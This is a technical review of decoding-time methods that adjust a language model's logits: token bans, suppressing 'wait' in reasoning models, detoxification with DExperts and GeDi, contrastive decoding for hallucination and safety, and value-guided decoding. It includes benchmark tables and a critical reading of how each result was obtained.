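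They tested whether the position of a ban matters, using 100 school-level math problems from GSM8K. When they banned the model's top two token choices only inside words, accuracy was between 1% and 5% in all four model families. Gemma-3-12B scored 1% with these bans and 81% with bans at word starts, even though the word-start bans pushed it further from its preferred tokens on average. At the start of a word the model can often choose a synonym, but once the word has begun there is usually only one correct way to finish it. This explains why banning a piece such as "atonic" is risky, and it may also explain the spelling mistakes in the *Antislop* tests.

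Computer code offers few alternatives even at the start of a word. Python, for example, has no other word for "def" or "return". On HumanEval, a set of exercises in writing Python functions, nearly every model scored zero under the word-start bans, and the one exception solved only 1 of the 102 problems it had solved without them. An ordinary ban list could cause similar failures if it included "for", "not" or "with", which are Python keywords as well as English words. Similarly, models fail multiple-choice tests because the ban removes the letter of the answer they have chosen.

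How well a model copes with bans in ordinary language depends on its size and training. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems that each model still solved when its top choice was banned at the start of every word, counting only the problems it solved without bans. A base model has been trained only to continue text, while an instruction-tuned model has also been trained to follow requests.

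| Model | Base version (%) | Instruction-tuned version (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25 | 90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 48 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 15 | 45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14 | 16 |

Among the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, the figure rises from 6% with half a billion parameters to 93% with 32 billion. Larger models are evidently better at finding another way to say the same thing, though the rewording makes answers about 1.4 times as long on average.

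Kamijo and colleagues read 64 wrong responses that Llama-3.1-8B gave under bans to problems it got right without them. The model failed to reach an answer more often than it made a simple arithmetic slip, which happened in only a few responses. In one case it wrote 216 as 200 + 16, then as 200 + 10 + 6, then as 200 + 10 + 5 + 1, and so on until it ran out of tokens.

### Banning "wait" to shorten reasoning

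Reasoning models often write "Wait" or "Hmm" before checking a step or trying another approach, sometimes long after they have found the right answer. Banning those words seems like a simple way to save tokens. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) tested this idea, which they called NoWait, in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*.

Researchers had the model QwQ-32B write 32 sets of answers to AIME 2025, a school mathematics competition, and picked out frequent words that mark reflection. Their published list of 17 entries includes "wait" and "alternatively", interjections such as "hmm" and "oh", words for checking such as "verify", and very common words such as "but", "now" and "any". For each model, a program then found every token in the vocabulary that contains one of these words, and the researchers removed unreasonable matches by hand, such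 as "Ohio" for "oh". This manual step is important because "any" also occurs in "many", "now" in "know" and "but" in "distribution". During generation, the software gives every token on the final list a large negative logit.

The main experiments used three models, with five runs per test and a limit of 32,768 tokens. A reply unfinished at the limit counted as wrong. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, and the reduction in length. AMC 2023 is an easier competition than AIME.

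| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | +4.3, 30% shorter | −2.0, 16% shorter | +1.3, 31% shorter |
| Phi4-Reasoning-Plus | +6.0, 29% shorter | −0.7, 26% shorter | +3.3, 23% shorter |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.8, 13% shorter | +2.0, 16% shorter | −2.2, 14% shorter |

The savings are consistent, but the changes in accuracy are mixed and mostly too small to interpret. Five runs of AIME's 30 questions give 150 answers, so a two-point drop means three more wrong answers. The word list also came from AIME 2025, so AIME 2025 is not a fully independent test.

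The ban did more harm on questions about images. Wang and colleagues tested two models on four sets of these questions, and accuracy fell in all eight comparisons. QvQ-72B-Preview lost between 0.1 and 4 percentage points, and its answers became 21 to 30% shorter. Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, a smaller model, lost about two points on three of the sets. On the fourth, EMMA-mini, its reasoning became 60% shorter and its accuracy fell from 34.75% to 27.5%, a loss of more than a fifth of its correct answers. The paper's summary that NoWait preserves the models' usefulness overstates the result in this case.

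### Distilled models and hard problems

The largest losses in mathematics occurred in distilled models, which learn to reason by imitating another model's written reasoning. Wang and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. These models lost about as much as Qwen3-32B on AMC 2023, but they lost more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. They argue that imitation makes a model's reasoning depend on words such as "wait", whereas the larger model, which they describe as trained by reinforcement learning, can reason without them.

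All of the distilled models in this comparison were also smaller. Larger models coped much better with the bans in *Decoding-Level Taboo*, so size alone could explain part of the gap. The difference in training is not clear-cut either. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026), which traces where models acquire the word "wait", lists QwQ-32B and the Qwen3 series among models that also learned from written reasoning.

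Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, got a milder result from an even smaller distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. They banned "wait", "hmm", "hold on", "okay", "alternatively", "maybe", "but" and "however" on six mathematics tests. They report that, on average, replies became 30.6% shorter and accuracy stayed level, at 44.0% against 43.9%. But the six scores they print show a slight drop when weighted equally, from 41.5% without the ban to 40.9% with it. Four fell by 1.5 to 1.7 points, including both years of AIME, and two rose.

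The length limit probably helped the ban here. Ding and colleagues stopped every reply at 8,192 tokens, and the unaltered model's AIME replies averaged more than 7,200, so many must have reached the limit. A ban that shortens replies lets more of them finish, which can offset errors it causes elsewhere. Ding and colleagues also report that the share of failures due to excessive reflection or cut-off replies fell from 86% to 37%.

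They also found that wrong answers contained twice as many of these words as right ones. The complexity of the problems could explain this, so it does not show that the words cause the errors. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) reports that three families of models use reflection words more often as problems become more complex, and models also make more mistakes on complex problems. An experiment gives better evidence that one "wait" makes another more likely. Ding and colleagues inserted a single "wait" into 100 replies that had none, and the probability of another rose about a hundredfold over the next 20 tokens.

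### Later tests

The closest follow-up from 2026, *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng), banned a wider set of words in two distilled DeepSeek models. Its list included "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively" but also "I", "we", "let" and "consider". Two comparison tests banned random words and ordinary words that the model uses about as often as the reflection words. The table gives accuracy in per cent on first attempts. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

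| Model and test | No ban | Reflection words | Random words | Equally frequent words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, BIG-Bench Hard | 28.0 | 28.5 | 25.7 | 27.5 |
| 1.5B, MMLU-Pro | 7.7 | 8.9 | 8.8 | 8.2 |
| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 15.1 | 10.1 | 7.3 | 10.0 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 78.6 | 75.6 | 74.6 | 74.4 |
| 7B, BIG-Bench Hard | 63.7 | 66.0 | 61.5 | 64.9 |
| 7B, MMLU-Pro | 38.7 | 41.5 | 39.0 | 39.4 |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 21.6 | 23.4 | 20.1 | 20.5 |
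| 7B, GSM8K | 91.2 | 89.5 | 88.8 | 88.4 |

Banning reflection words did less harm in every row than banning other words, so they seem more dispensable than most. But the comparison is a fairly weak test, because the random list contained "total", "value", "first" and "next", which a model needs to explain a calculation. All three bans raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro, so part of the gain may be unrelated to reflection. In mathematics, the smaller model lost a third of its score on AIME, and both models did slightly worse on GSM8K.

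Yu and colleagues stopped replies at 4,096 tokens, which makes their AIME results hard to compare with NoWait's. In *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) gave the same 7-billion-parameter model about 32,000 tokens. It used 13,800 on average and solved 50.8% of AIME 2024, compared with 21.6% under the 4,096-token limit. The shorter limit must have cut off many replies, which gives an advantage to any ban that saves tokens.

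Liu and colleagues also tried a more selective ban. They noticed that models often use "wait" only to confirm something already established, and that the word tends to have a lower probability there than when it opens other kinds of reflection. Their software bans "wait" only where its probability is below a threshold. With the best threshold for each of five models, replies became 8.4 to 18.7% shorter, and average accuracy over four mathematics tests changed by less than one point.

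At the highest threshold, 0.9, the software also removes many confident uses of the word, and accuracy on AIME 2024 fell for all five models. The three distilled models lost 3.4 to 4.1 points, while QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B each lost 1.6. The distilled model that lost the most also has 32 billion parameters. This is weak evidence that training matters as well as size, because the gap between that model and QwQ-32B is only six answers out of 240.

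A modest negative bias should have a similar selective effect without a threshold. A bias of −2 lowers the probability of "wait" from 0.3 to 0.05, but from 0.95 only to 0.72. These studies mostly tested outright bans, so it is unclear how much of the saving a mild bias would keep. Liu and colleagues did include an earlier method that adjusts logits only within a limited stretch of text, and it changed the length of replies by only −3.8% to +0.3%.

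### The word and the behaviour it signals

Banning "wait" can change only the wording of a model's reasoning, or it can stop the model from checking its work. Liu and colleagues give an example of each, from a model working out how many ways three mathematics books and five English books can be arranged on a shelf if each group must stay together. They had the model continue four times from one point in its reasoning, and it checked its work every time, starting with "Wait", "Let me double-check", "But wait" or "Just to make sure", so a ban there would change only the wording. At a later point, one continuation began with "Wait" and looked back at the earlier approach, while the other three went straight to the result. Banning the word at that point would remove the check.

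Liu and colleagues treat the second kind of check as redundant, but in this example the model's final answer of 4,320 is wrong. The correct answer is 1,440 (2 × 6 × 120), because the two groups can stand in only two orders. The model's own check missed the error, but a real check would have justified the tokens it used.

*Oops, Wait* (2026) draws a similar distinction by finding the point where the probability of the answer suddenly jumps. Before the jump, "wait" usually introduces a change of direction or a new idea, and after it, "wait" usually introduces a second look at something already settled. An outright ban removes both uses. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026), which proposes a rival method, objects to NoWait for this reason, warning that it can disrupt reasoning and lower accuracy. The rival method keeps the words and uses them as cues to test whether the model has reasoned enough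 to answer.

There is good evidence that models can reason without writing "wait". Kou and colleagues examined 18 models trained with reinforcement learning from base models that rarely used the word. Accuracy on a set of 500 MATH problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but 17 of the 18 still used "wait" fewer than 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens. One of them, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, improved from 10.8% to 91.4% and wrote it four times in nearly 2.4 million tokens. Models mostly learn to write "wait" from training texts that contain written reasoning.

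That finding concerns models that never relied on "wait", but a ban takes the word away from models that do. To test what the word signals in such a model, Kou and colleagues gave a version of OLMo-3 partial solutions, some with a planted arithmetic error. The model wrote "wait" within two sentences after 73.7% of the solutions with an error and 25.4% of those without one. The word is therefore informative, despite many false alarms. Banning it would suppress a reaction that usually comes at the right time, unless the model uses different words to express it.

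Models often continue to reflect when words are banned. Yu and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini judge whether replies still contained checking or reconsideration. With the ban in place, the 7-billion-parameter model still reflected in a large share of its replies, and on GSM8K almost all of its reflective replies kept some reflection. In one, the model wrote "There must be a mistake in my understanding", went back to the problem and corrected its answer. Wang and colleagues saw the same in an example from Qwen3-32B, where the shortened reasoning kept two useful checks and dropped several repeated derivations.

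When Yu and colleagues told the model in the prompt to use formal language and avoid the listed words, the effect was nearly the opposite of banning them. The model stopped reflecting altogether in many of its GSM8K replies, but on MMLU-Pro the instruction sometimes made it use "wait" more often. Counting the word is therefore a poor way to tell whether a model is still checking its work.

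## What happens when a second model sets the biases?

A second model can compute a new bias for every token at every step, which removes the main weakness of a fixed list. Around 2021, researchers used this idea to make an older model's text much less toxic, though somewhat less fluent. The simplest version of the method, however, promotes tokens that make no sense, because the two models can differ most on tokens to which both assign almost no probability. Researchers usually fix this by discarding implausible tokens first. In several experiments, this filtering alone produced most of the improvement that had been credited to the second model.

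### From two sets of scores to one bias

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, steered one language model with two others. They trained an "expert" on text with a desired quality and an "anti-expert" on text with the opposite quality. At each step all three models read the same prefix, which adds computation, and the software calculates

new logit = logit + α × (expert's logit − anti-expert's logit)

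where α sets the strength. This is the same as multiplying each token's probability by (P₊/P₋)^α and rescaling, where P₊ and P₋ are the token's probabilities under the expert and the anti-expert.

Their example is the prefix "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed", which can continue with "his" (perhaps his coat) or "her". Suppose the main model gives "her" a probability of 0.5 and "his" 0.3, the expert gives them 0.3 and 0.4, and the anti-expert gives them 0.6 and 0.2. If α is 2, "her" receives a bias of −1.4 and "his" a bias of +1.4, which makes "his" 9.6 times as likely as "her". After a different prefix, the same two tokens might receive no bias at all.

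The subtraction cancels whatever the two extra models have in common. A model trained on favourable film reviews and one trained on hostile reviews both give "cinematic" a high probability, so the word gets little or no bias.

In *GeDi*, Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) earlier obtained a similar signal from one extra model. They trained a small model to write either desired or undesired text on request, and ran it both ways at each step. For each candidate token, Bayes' rule turns the two sets of probabilities into the chance that the text so far, with that token added, is of the desired kind. The software multiplies the main model's probability for the token by that chance raised to a power ω.

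If the exponentiated reward is 1 for a desired text and 0 for any other, this chance is an estimate of the token's soft value. An ω of 1 would then give the ideal correction if the estimate were right. GeDi's default is 30, at which a token with a chance of 0.9 gains 12.2 in logits over a token with a chance of 0.6. GeDi also averages the evidence over the length of the text, which pulls the chances towards one half and partly offsets the large ω.

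### Detoxifying GPT-2

Liu and colleagues tested both methods on GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019. They trained the expert on about 1.4 million nontoxic online comments and the anti-expert on about 160,000 toxic ones. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they used every method to generate 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens. They measured perplexity with a larger GPT-2 model.

| Method | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation (%) | Perplexity |
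|---|---|---|
| Unaltered GPT-2 | 52.0 | 25.45 |
| GeDi | 21.7 | 60.03 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 19.1 | 52.02 |
| DExperts, small extra models | 11.8 | 38.20 |
| DExperts, large extra models | 12.8 | 32.41 |

In tests by Liu and colleagues, DExperts with large extra models cut toxicity by three quarters and raised perplexity by 27%. Human raters found its text as fluent as GPT-2's. GeDi more than doubled perplexity in the same tests. Krause and colleagues had reported no loss of quality with GeDi, but they used greedy decoding with a repetition penalty, whereas Liu and colleagues sampled.

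The order of operations may explain part of the difference. DExperts first applies top-p to the main model's probabilities and then adds the bias only to the tokens that remain, so the bias can't bring back a token that top-p removed. GeDi reweights the whole vocabulary, and its filter removes tokens that look undesirable rather than implausible.

Truncating first does not guarantee sensible text. In a small rewriting trial, Liu and colleagues used a strength of −4 to make the sentence "I love cats and seeing them play with yarn" negative. The result was the same sentence with "yarn" replaced by "rotten cereal".

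### Harm to text in minority dialects

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found that detoxification made GPT-2 much worse at handling African-American English. They applied GeDi and three other methods, then measured perplexity on nontoxic tweets in that dialect and on equivalent tweets in what they call White-Aligned English. Without GeDi, perplexity was about three times as high on the African-American English tweets. As they increased GeDi's ω, the ratio rose to almost 400. Perplexity is an exponential of average log probability, so tokens in the African-American English tweets lost on average about 4.9 more in log probability than tokens in the other tweets, which is comparable to a bias of −4.9 on every token of the dialect.

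Human raters also compared continuations by the detoxified models with those from plain GPT-2. All the methods did worse on African-American English prompts, and the largest drop was in staying on topic. Raters preferred GeDi's text on that measure half as often as on White-Aligned English prompts. One of GeDi's continuations began "Mine uh unlimited number".

Xu and colleagues blame the labelled comments used to teach a model what counts as toxic. Annotators who do not know African-American English often mark it as toxic, and many toxic comments attack minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" become associated with toxicity. The harm also appeared with a filter that generated ten texts and kept the least toxic. This supports their explanation, since the filter used the same labels as the other methods but did not change any logits.

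They did not test DExperts, but its extra models learned from the same collection of comments. Liu and colleagues also measured toxicity with an automatic classifier, and they warn that such classifiers overestimate toxicity in text by or about minorities. A method that merely avoided a minority dialect would therefore score as less toxic. The ratio of 400 comes from one old model at high strength, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect is in current models. But any second model that learns from skewed labels will turn them into biases.

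### How "Net-Message" gets the highest score

In *DExperts*, the extra models had to be trained for each purpose. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, used two existing models of different sizes from the same family, such as OPT-13B and OPT-125M. Small models repeat themselves and drift off topic more than large ones, so a token that gains probability in the large model is often a good choice. Each token's score is

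contrast = ln(probability under the large model) − ln(probability under the small model)

In one of the paper's examples, the text has already mentioned Honolulu and Hawaii, and a good next token is "1961". The large model gives "1961" a probability of only 0.1, but the contrast raises it above the repetitive alternatives "Hawaii" and "Honolulu".

The contrast raises "Net-Message" even further, although that token makes no sense there. Its probability is 3 in a billion under the large model and 8 in 100 trillion under the small one. The first is 37,500 times the second, and the logarithm of that ratio is about 10.5. Li and colleagues give 10.6, presumably from unrounded probabilities. That is the highest contrast of any token at that step. To match it, "1961" would need a probability below three in a million under the small model.

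The formula makes the opposite error with easy tokens. The tokenizer splits "unicorn" into "unic" and "orn". After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so its contrast is 0.0006. A token with a probability of one in a billion under the small model and two in a billion under the large one has a contrast of 0.69, so the software would choose it over "orn" and leave the word unfinished.

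Both errors have the same cause. No probability exceeds 1, so a token's contrast is at most −ln(its probability under the small model). This limit is 0.01 for a token to which the small model assigns 0.99, and 30 for "Net-Message", so only tokens that the small model almost rules out can score high. Most of these tokens are nonsense, and training does little to make either model distinguish a probability of one in a billion from one in a trillion, which leaves the ratio between the two models' probabilities nearly arbitrary. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, some of these ratios will be enormous.

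### What the plausibility constraint keeps and discards

Li and colleagues fix both errors with a plausibility constraint. Before comparing contrasts, they apply min-p at 0.1 to the large model's unaltered probabilities, which discards every token less than a tenth as likely as the top one.

The token "1961" has a probability of at least 0.1, so the top token does too, and the cut-off is at least 0.01. That is more than three million times the probability of "Net-Message". After "unic", the cut-off is 0.099 and the other tokens have a combined probability of 0.01, so only "orn" remains and it is chosen despite its low contrast.

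The second result holds more widely. Let p be the top token's probability and β the threshold, so that the cut-off is β × p. The other tokens share 1 − p, so none of them can reach the cut-off if 1 − p is less than β × p, which means that p is greater than 1/(1 + β). With β at 0.1, only the top token remains whenever the large model gives it a probability above 0.909, and the second model then has no influence. If the top token has a probability of only 0.1, as many as 91 tokens can remain. SWAI's candidate set, by comparison, always contains 100.

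Li and colleagues removed the constraint to see how much it mattered. They used GPT-2 XL as the large model and scored the texts on several measures, including MAUVE, which compares a collection of generated texts with human ones on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Measure | With constraint | Without constraint |
|---|---|---|
| MAUVE | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| Similarity of text to prompt | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Perplexity | 17.77 | 200,000 |
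| Variety of wording | 0.89 | 1.0 |

A perplexity of 200,000 is about four times the size of GPT-2's vocabulary, and so about four times what the text would score if every token had equal probability. The perfect score for variety is also misleading, because nonsense rarely contains repetition.

A constraint tight enough to prevent nonsense can also block the intended correction. It discards any token, even a correct one, whose probability under the large model is less than a tenth of the top token's, however much the contrast raises its score. If the large model gives a common misconception a probability of 0.6 and the truth 0.05, the truth falls below the cutoff of 0.06 and the second model cannot restore it. In the essay on tapestry weaving, where "Tapestry" had a probability of 99%, the constraint would leave no alternative. It would also leave no alternative to a toxic word if the main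 model gave that word a similarly high probability.

The constraint also doesn't ensure a good choice among the options that remain. In the shopping bill, both the right price and the wrong one would remain, and the contrast would determine which one is chosen.

### Does the contrast do the work?

Sampling from fewer tokens is closer to greedy decoding, so the constraint can improve results by itself on any task where greedy decoding does well. Two groups tested this on models that answer questions about images. Contrastive decoding is a popular remedy there for hallucination, which in this case means mentioning objects that are not in the picture. Both sets of scores come from the same model, which receives a degraded input the second time:

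- Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) adds noise to the image.
- Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) adds a misleading instruction.
- Self-introspective decoding (SID) keeps only the parts of the image that receive the least attention inside the model.

*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) uses POPE, a test with questions such as "Is there a cell phone in the image?" For that question, the model LLaVA-1.5-7B gave the correct answer, "No", a probability of 91.2% and "Yes" 8.8%, so ordinary sampling gets it wrong 8.8% of the time. The constraint removes "Yes" because its probability is below the 9.12% cut-off, so the model always answers this question correctly, even without contrast.

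Yin and colleagues then tested the constraint alone, on three models and three sets of POPE questions. Accuracy rose in all nine cases, by 1.2 to 1.6 percentage points and by 1.4 on average. The full methods, which combine contrast and constraint, gained an average of 2.0 points with VCD, 1.2 with SID and 0.9 with ICD. The constraint alone did better than SID and ICD and achieved about 70% of VCD's gain. They conclude that the constraint accounts for nearly all of the gains, which slightly overstates its share of VCD's gain.

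Some of the remaining gain may come from a general shift towards "Yes". Half of POPE's questions have "Yes" as the right answer. With greedy decoding on one set, LLaVA answered "Yes" only 39.2% of the time. VCD raised that share to 46.4% and accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6%. On another set, where LLaVA already answered "Yes" too often, VCD made it do so even more often, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%. As a control, Yin and colleagues changed close decisions to "Yes". This raised accuracy on the first set to 89.6%, higher than with VCD.

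*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, July 2026) extended the challenge to longer text. Three models described 500 images. The table gives the percentage of captions that mentioned at least one object not in the picture, so lower is better.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
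| Ordinary sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD with constraint | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| SID with constraint | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Constraint alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding did best on every model. The constraint alone beat both contrastive methods on the two newer models, so the contrast cancelled much of the constraint's benefit there. On LLaVA, SID did better than the constraint alone, but by only eight captions.

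Bendre and colleagues also replaced the contrast on LLaVA with random numbers of the same average size and spread. Hallucinations appeared in 51.4% of captions with numbers matched to VCD and 51.5% with numbers matched to SID, no worse than with the real contrasts.

On POPE, Bendre and colleagues replaced the contrast with an ordinary logit bias, one constant that favoured "Yes" equally on all 9,000 questions. The best constant gave 86.86% accuracy, against 85.49% for greedy decoding, and beat all three contrastive methods. They chose the constant using the same questions they scored it on, which slightly inflates its accuracy. Still, running the model a second time at every step should do better than adding a fixed number. When LLaVA wrongly answered "Yes", VCD made "Yes" more likely in 96.5% of cases.

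These results do not carry over directly to stories and articles, where greedy decoding does badly. In Li and colleagues' tests, greedy text from GPT-2 XL scored at most 0.14 on MAUVE, while contrastive decoding scored at least 0.92. Raters also judged the contrastive text more coherent than top-p samples 2.6 times as often as they judged it less coherent. Contrastive decoding cannot have made gains like these just by becoming nearly greedy. But Li and colleagues also used beam search to look for the text with the highest contrast. When they sampled instead, MAUVE fell from 0.92 to 0.85, just below the 0.87 for top-p sampling on what appears to be the same set of Wikipedia articles. Their main comparison also leaves out sampling under the constraint alone, the control that was so informative in the image tests.

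### Where a contrast does help

In November 2026, Chen, Li and colleagues answered the critics in *CONCOR* by measuring the contrast before any filtering. They made 2,000 multiple-choice questions, each with an image and a list of five objects, only one of which was in the image. For each question, they checked whether the contrast raised the correct object's score relative to the average of the other four. They also tested a fourth method, AvisC, which degrades the input by keeping only the parts of the image that attract unusually strong attention. The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

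| Method | Contrast favours correct object (% of questions) | Accuracy at strength 1 (%) | Accuracy at strength 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contrast | – | 71.1 | 71.1 |
| VCD | 41.6 | 69.2 | 63.3 |
| ICD | 93.6 | 77.5 | 83.2 |
| SID | 74.7 | 81.5 | 77.2 |
| AvisC | 98.3 | 83.1 | 87.2 |

The VCD result supports the critics, since its contrast was wrong more often than right. The other three methods improved accuracy, and the first column helps explain their results at higher strength. Tripling the strength triples every bias without changing its direction. This helped ICD and AvisC, whose biases nearly always pointed the right way. At strength 1, SID corrected 288 answers but made 81 correct ones wrong, and at strength 3 it lost part of its gain.

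AvisC improved multiple-choice accuracy on all four models that Chen and colleagues tested. ICD was less reliable, and on InstructBLIP-Vicuna-13B it cut accuracy from 21.8% to 12.8%. Higher multiple-choice accuracy did not guarantee better free text. When LLaVA described images at length, 48.0% of its replies contained a hallucination with AvisC and 46.4% without it. SID lowered the figure to 39.0%.

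The comparison is also limited because Chen and colleagues tested the methods against ordinary sampling, not greedy decoding. If a degraded input makes the model less certain, subtracting the scores it produces widens the lead of whichever object was already ahead. That would make sampling behave more like greedy decoding, and it would also count as favouring the correct object whenever the model was already right. Comparing the methods with greedy decoding would show how much of the gain remains.

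*PromptCD* (Bi, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports consistent gains in helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness from contrasting one model under two opposite prompts. For instance, one prompt asks the model to answer from a supplied text and the other from its own knowledge. The paper's analysis of an older Llama 2 model shows why this could work. The researchers supplied the false statement that the official language of France is English. The prompt to answer from the text raised the logit of "English" from 12.2 to 17.1 and lowered that of "French" from 19.3 to 17.6, which still left "French" ahead by 0.5.

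Contrasting the two runs would amplify the change. Suppose the second prompt restored both logits to their original values. The differences would be +4.9 for "English" and −1.7 for "French", so even a strength of 0.1 would put "English" ahead. Both tokens are probable enough to pass the constraint. A second set of scores suits this case because two strong candidates are nearly level and the runs differ for a known reason. The critics' experiments covered only questions and captions about images, so they do not test this use.

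### Safety against quality

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, ran a pilot study on the use of contrastive decoding to prevent harmful replies. Their main model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The second was a version of the same model with its safety training undone, which they also instructed to obey any request. At each step they calculated

new logit = main model's logit − α × second model's logit

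and raised α from 0 to 1. The share of replies that a classifier marked as harmful fell from 12.28% to 6.55%. Quality collapsed at the same time. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each reply with one of its own, and on questions that the model had already answered safely, the quality score fell from 64.5 to nearly 0.

Much of this damage probably comes from the formula. On a harmless question, the two models should produce similar logits. If the logits were identical, the formula would multiply the original logits by (1 − α), which is the same as dividing them by a temperature of 1/(1 − α). That temperature is 2 when α is 0.5 and 4 when α is 0.75. When α is 1, whatever the logits share cancels, and tiny differences between the models determine every token, as happened with "unicorn". The *DExperts* formula avoids this because its expert and anti-expert logits cancel when they match, leaving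 the main model's logits unchanged.

Hu and colleagues also used no plausibility constraint. They describe applying top-k and top-p after the subtraction, when nonsense tokens may already rank first. The pilot is therefore strong evidence against this version of contrastive decoding but weaker evidence against safety contrasts in general.

The gain in safety is also hard to interpret. Under the classifier's instructions, a reply counts as harmful only if the harm is unambiguous, so an unreadable reply counts as safe. Some of the fall in harmful replies from 12.28% to 6.55% may therefore come from replies that had stopped making sense. Hu and colleagues concluded that the contrast should act only where a reply is becoming harmful. With α still at 1 and a guard model triggering the contrast only on those stretches, 4.57% of replies were harmful and the quality score was 49.63.

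## Should the bias apply at every token or only at some?

A rule that a text must never break, such as a ban, has to apply at every token. But a second model makes errors, so applying its bias at more tokens creates more chances for an error to change the text. *CARE* preserved much more quality when it applied its contrast only where a reply was becoming harmful. In later experiments, intervening at a well-chosen subset of tokens was usually about as safe as intervening at all of them and often left replies more helpful. It is less clear how to choose the tokens. One method from 2026 intervenes where the main model is uncertain and another where the guiding model is certain, so one may intervene at a token that the other leaves unchanged.

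### Adding a forecast to each token's score

In value-guided decoding, a second model reads the text so far with a candidate token added, and estimates the reward that the finished text will earn. This estimate is the candidate's value. The software then calculates

new logit = logit + β × value

where β sets the strength. With accurate values, this comes close to the ideal correction, which is the logarithm of the soft value. In the shopping bill, the ideal correction favoured "20" by 0.89, and the expected rewards, 0.95 for "20" and 0.05 for "30", differ by 0.90.

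The hard part is getting accurate values. ARGS, a method from 2024, takes them from an ordinary reward model, which developers train on pairs of complete replies to score the one people preferred higher. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that this training leaves the scores of unfinished texts undetermined. In an extreme example from the paper, a reward model gives every unfinished text a score of zero and differentiates only between complete replies. It fits the training data perfectly but gives no guidance until the last token. Another model could fit the same data equally well and favour bad candidates throughout the reply.

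Transfer Q*, also from 2024, extends each candidate by several tokens before scoring the result. This gives the reward model more text to score, but the score is noisy because it depends on just one of many possible continuations.

### How small errors add up

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty et al., 2025) uses a toy model to show what happens when value estimates are slightly wrong. The model writes A, B or C with equal probability, and a text earns a reward of 1 if it contains no C. With exact values, C never appears and A and B each have a probability of 0.5.

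Suppose the estimate is 10% too high whenever the latest token is A. The probability of A rises from 0.50 to 0.52 at each step. A should appear more than 512 times in 21% of 1,000-token texts, but with the faulty estimates it does so in 76%. If the error affected only 200 of the 1,000 steps, the figure would be 31%. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the gap between the correct and faulty distributions grows at least as fast as the square root of the text's length, until they barely overlap. The bound for fixed lists grows at the same rate.

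In Rohatgi and colleagues' second example, the estimates are one token late, so a candidate's value reflects only the tokens before it. Every candidate then receives the same bias, which leaves their probabilities unchanged. A bad choice would show up only in the next estimate, so they let the software erase tokens as well as add them. The Antislop Sampler also backtracks to erase tokens, because it can recognise a banned phrase only once the phrase is complete.

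An error can also do serious damage in a single step if the main model gave the right token a probability close to 1. After "unic", the token "orn" had a probability of 0.99. Suppose another candidate has a probability of 0.005 and the second model's score for it is 5 too high. With β at 1, the software would choose that candidate 43% of the time and spoil the word. At a step with several good options, the same error might only replace one synonym with another.

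### What dense guidance did to helpfulness

In *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind *CARE*, compared several sources of values before testing when to use them. Their method is Sparse Inference-time Alignment (SIA). They collected about 117,000 responses to instructions from a safety dataset and a general one, and used a reward model to score each complete response. They then trained a value model, the same size as the language model it would guide, to give a score at every token.

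They tried two training objectives. The first pushes the value at every token towards the final reward, so if a response has a reward of 6, the target at every token is 6. When many responses share a beginning, the best prediction there is their average reward, and Rohatgi and colleagues note that this kind of training approaches the true values with enough data and a suitable model. But in their experiments, it gave nearly the same value to every token after the first few.

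The second objective requires only that the values average 6 over the whole response. Values of 9 in the first half and 3 in the second would satisfy it, so individual values need not predict the final reward. But when Hu and colleagues inserted "Banana elephant purple." halfway through general responses, the second version for Qwen3-1.7B scored those words 4.8 standard deviations below the rest, compared with 1.3 for the first version. This shows that the second version can detect words that are out of place, but not that it can predict a mistake such as the wrong price in the shopping bill.

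The table compares both versions with ARGS and Transfer Q*, all applied at every token. The language models had no instruction training. The scores are averages from a separate reward model over 100 harmful requests (safety) and 100 ordinary ones (helpfulness). Higher scores are better.

| Model and test | No guidance | ARGS | Transfer Q* | Value model, first objective | Value model, second objective |
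|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, safety | −6.47 | −3.51 | −4.52 | 12.99 | 16.25 |
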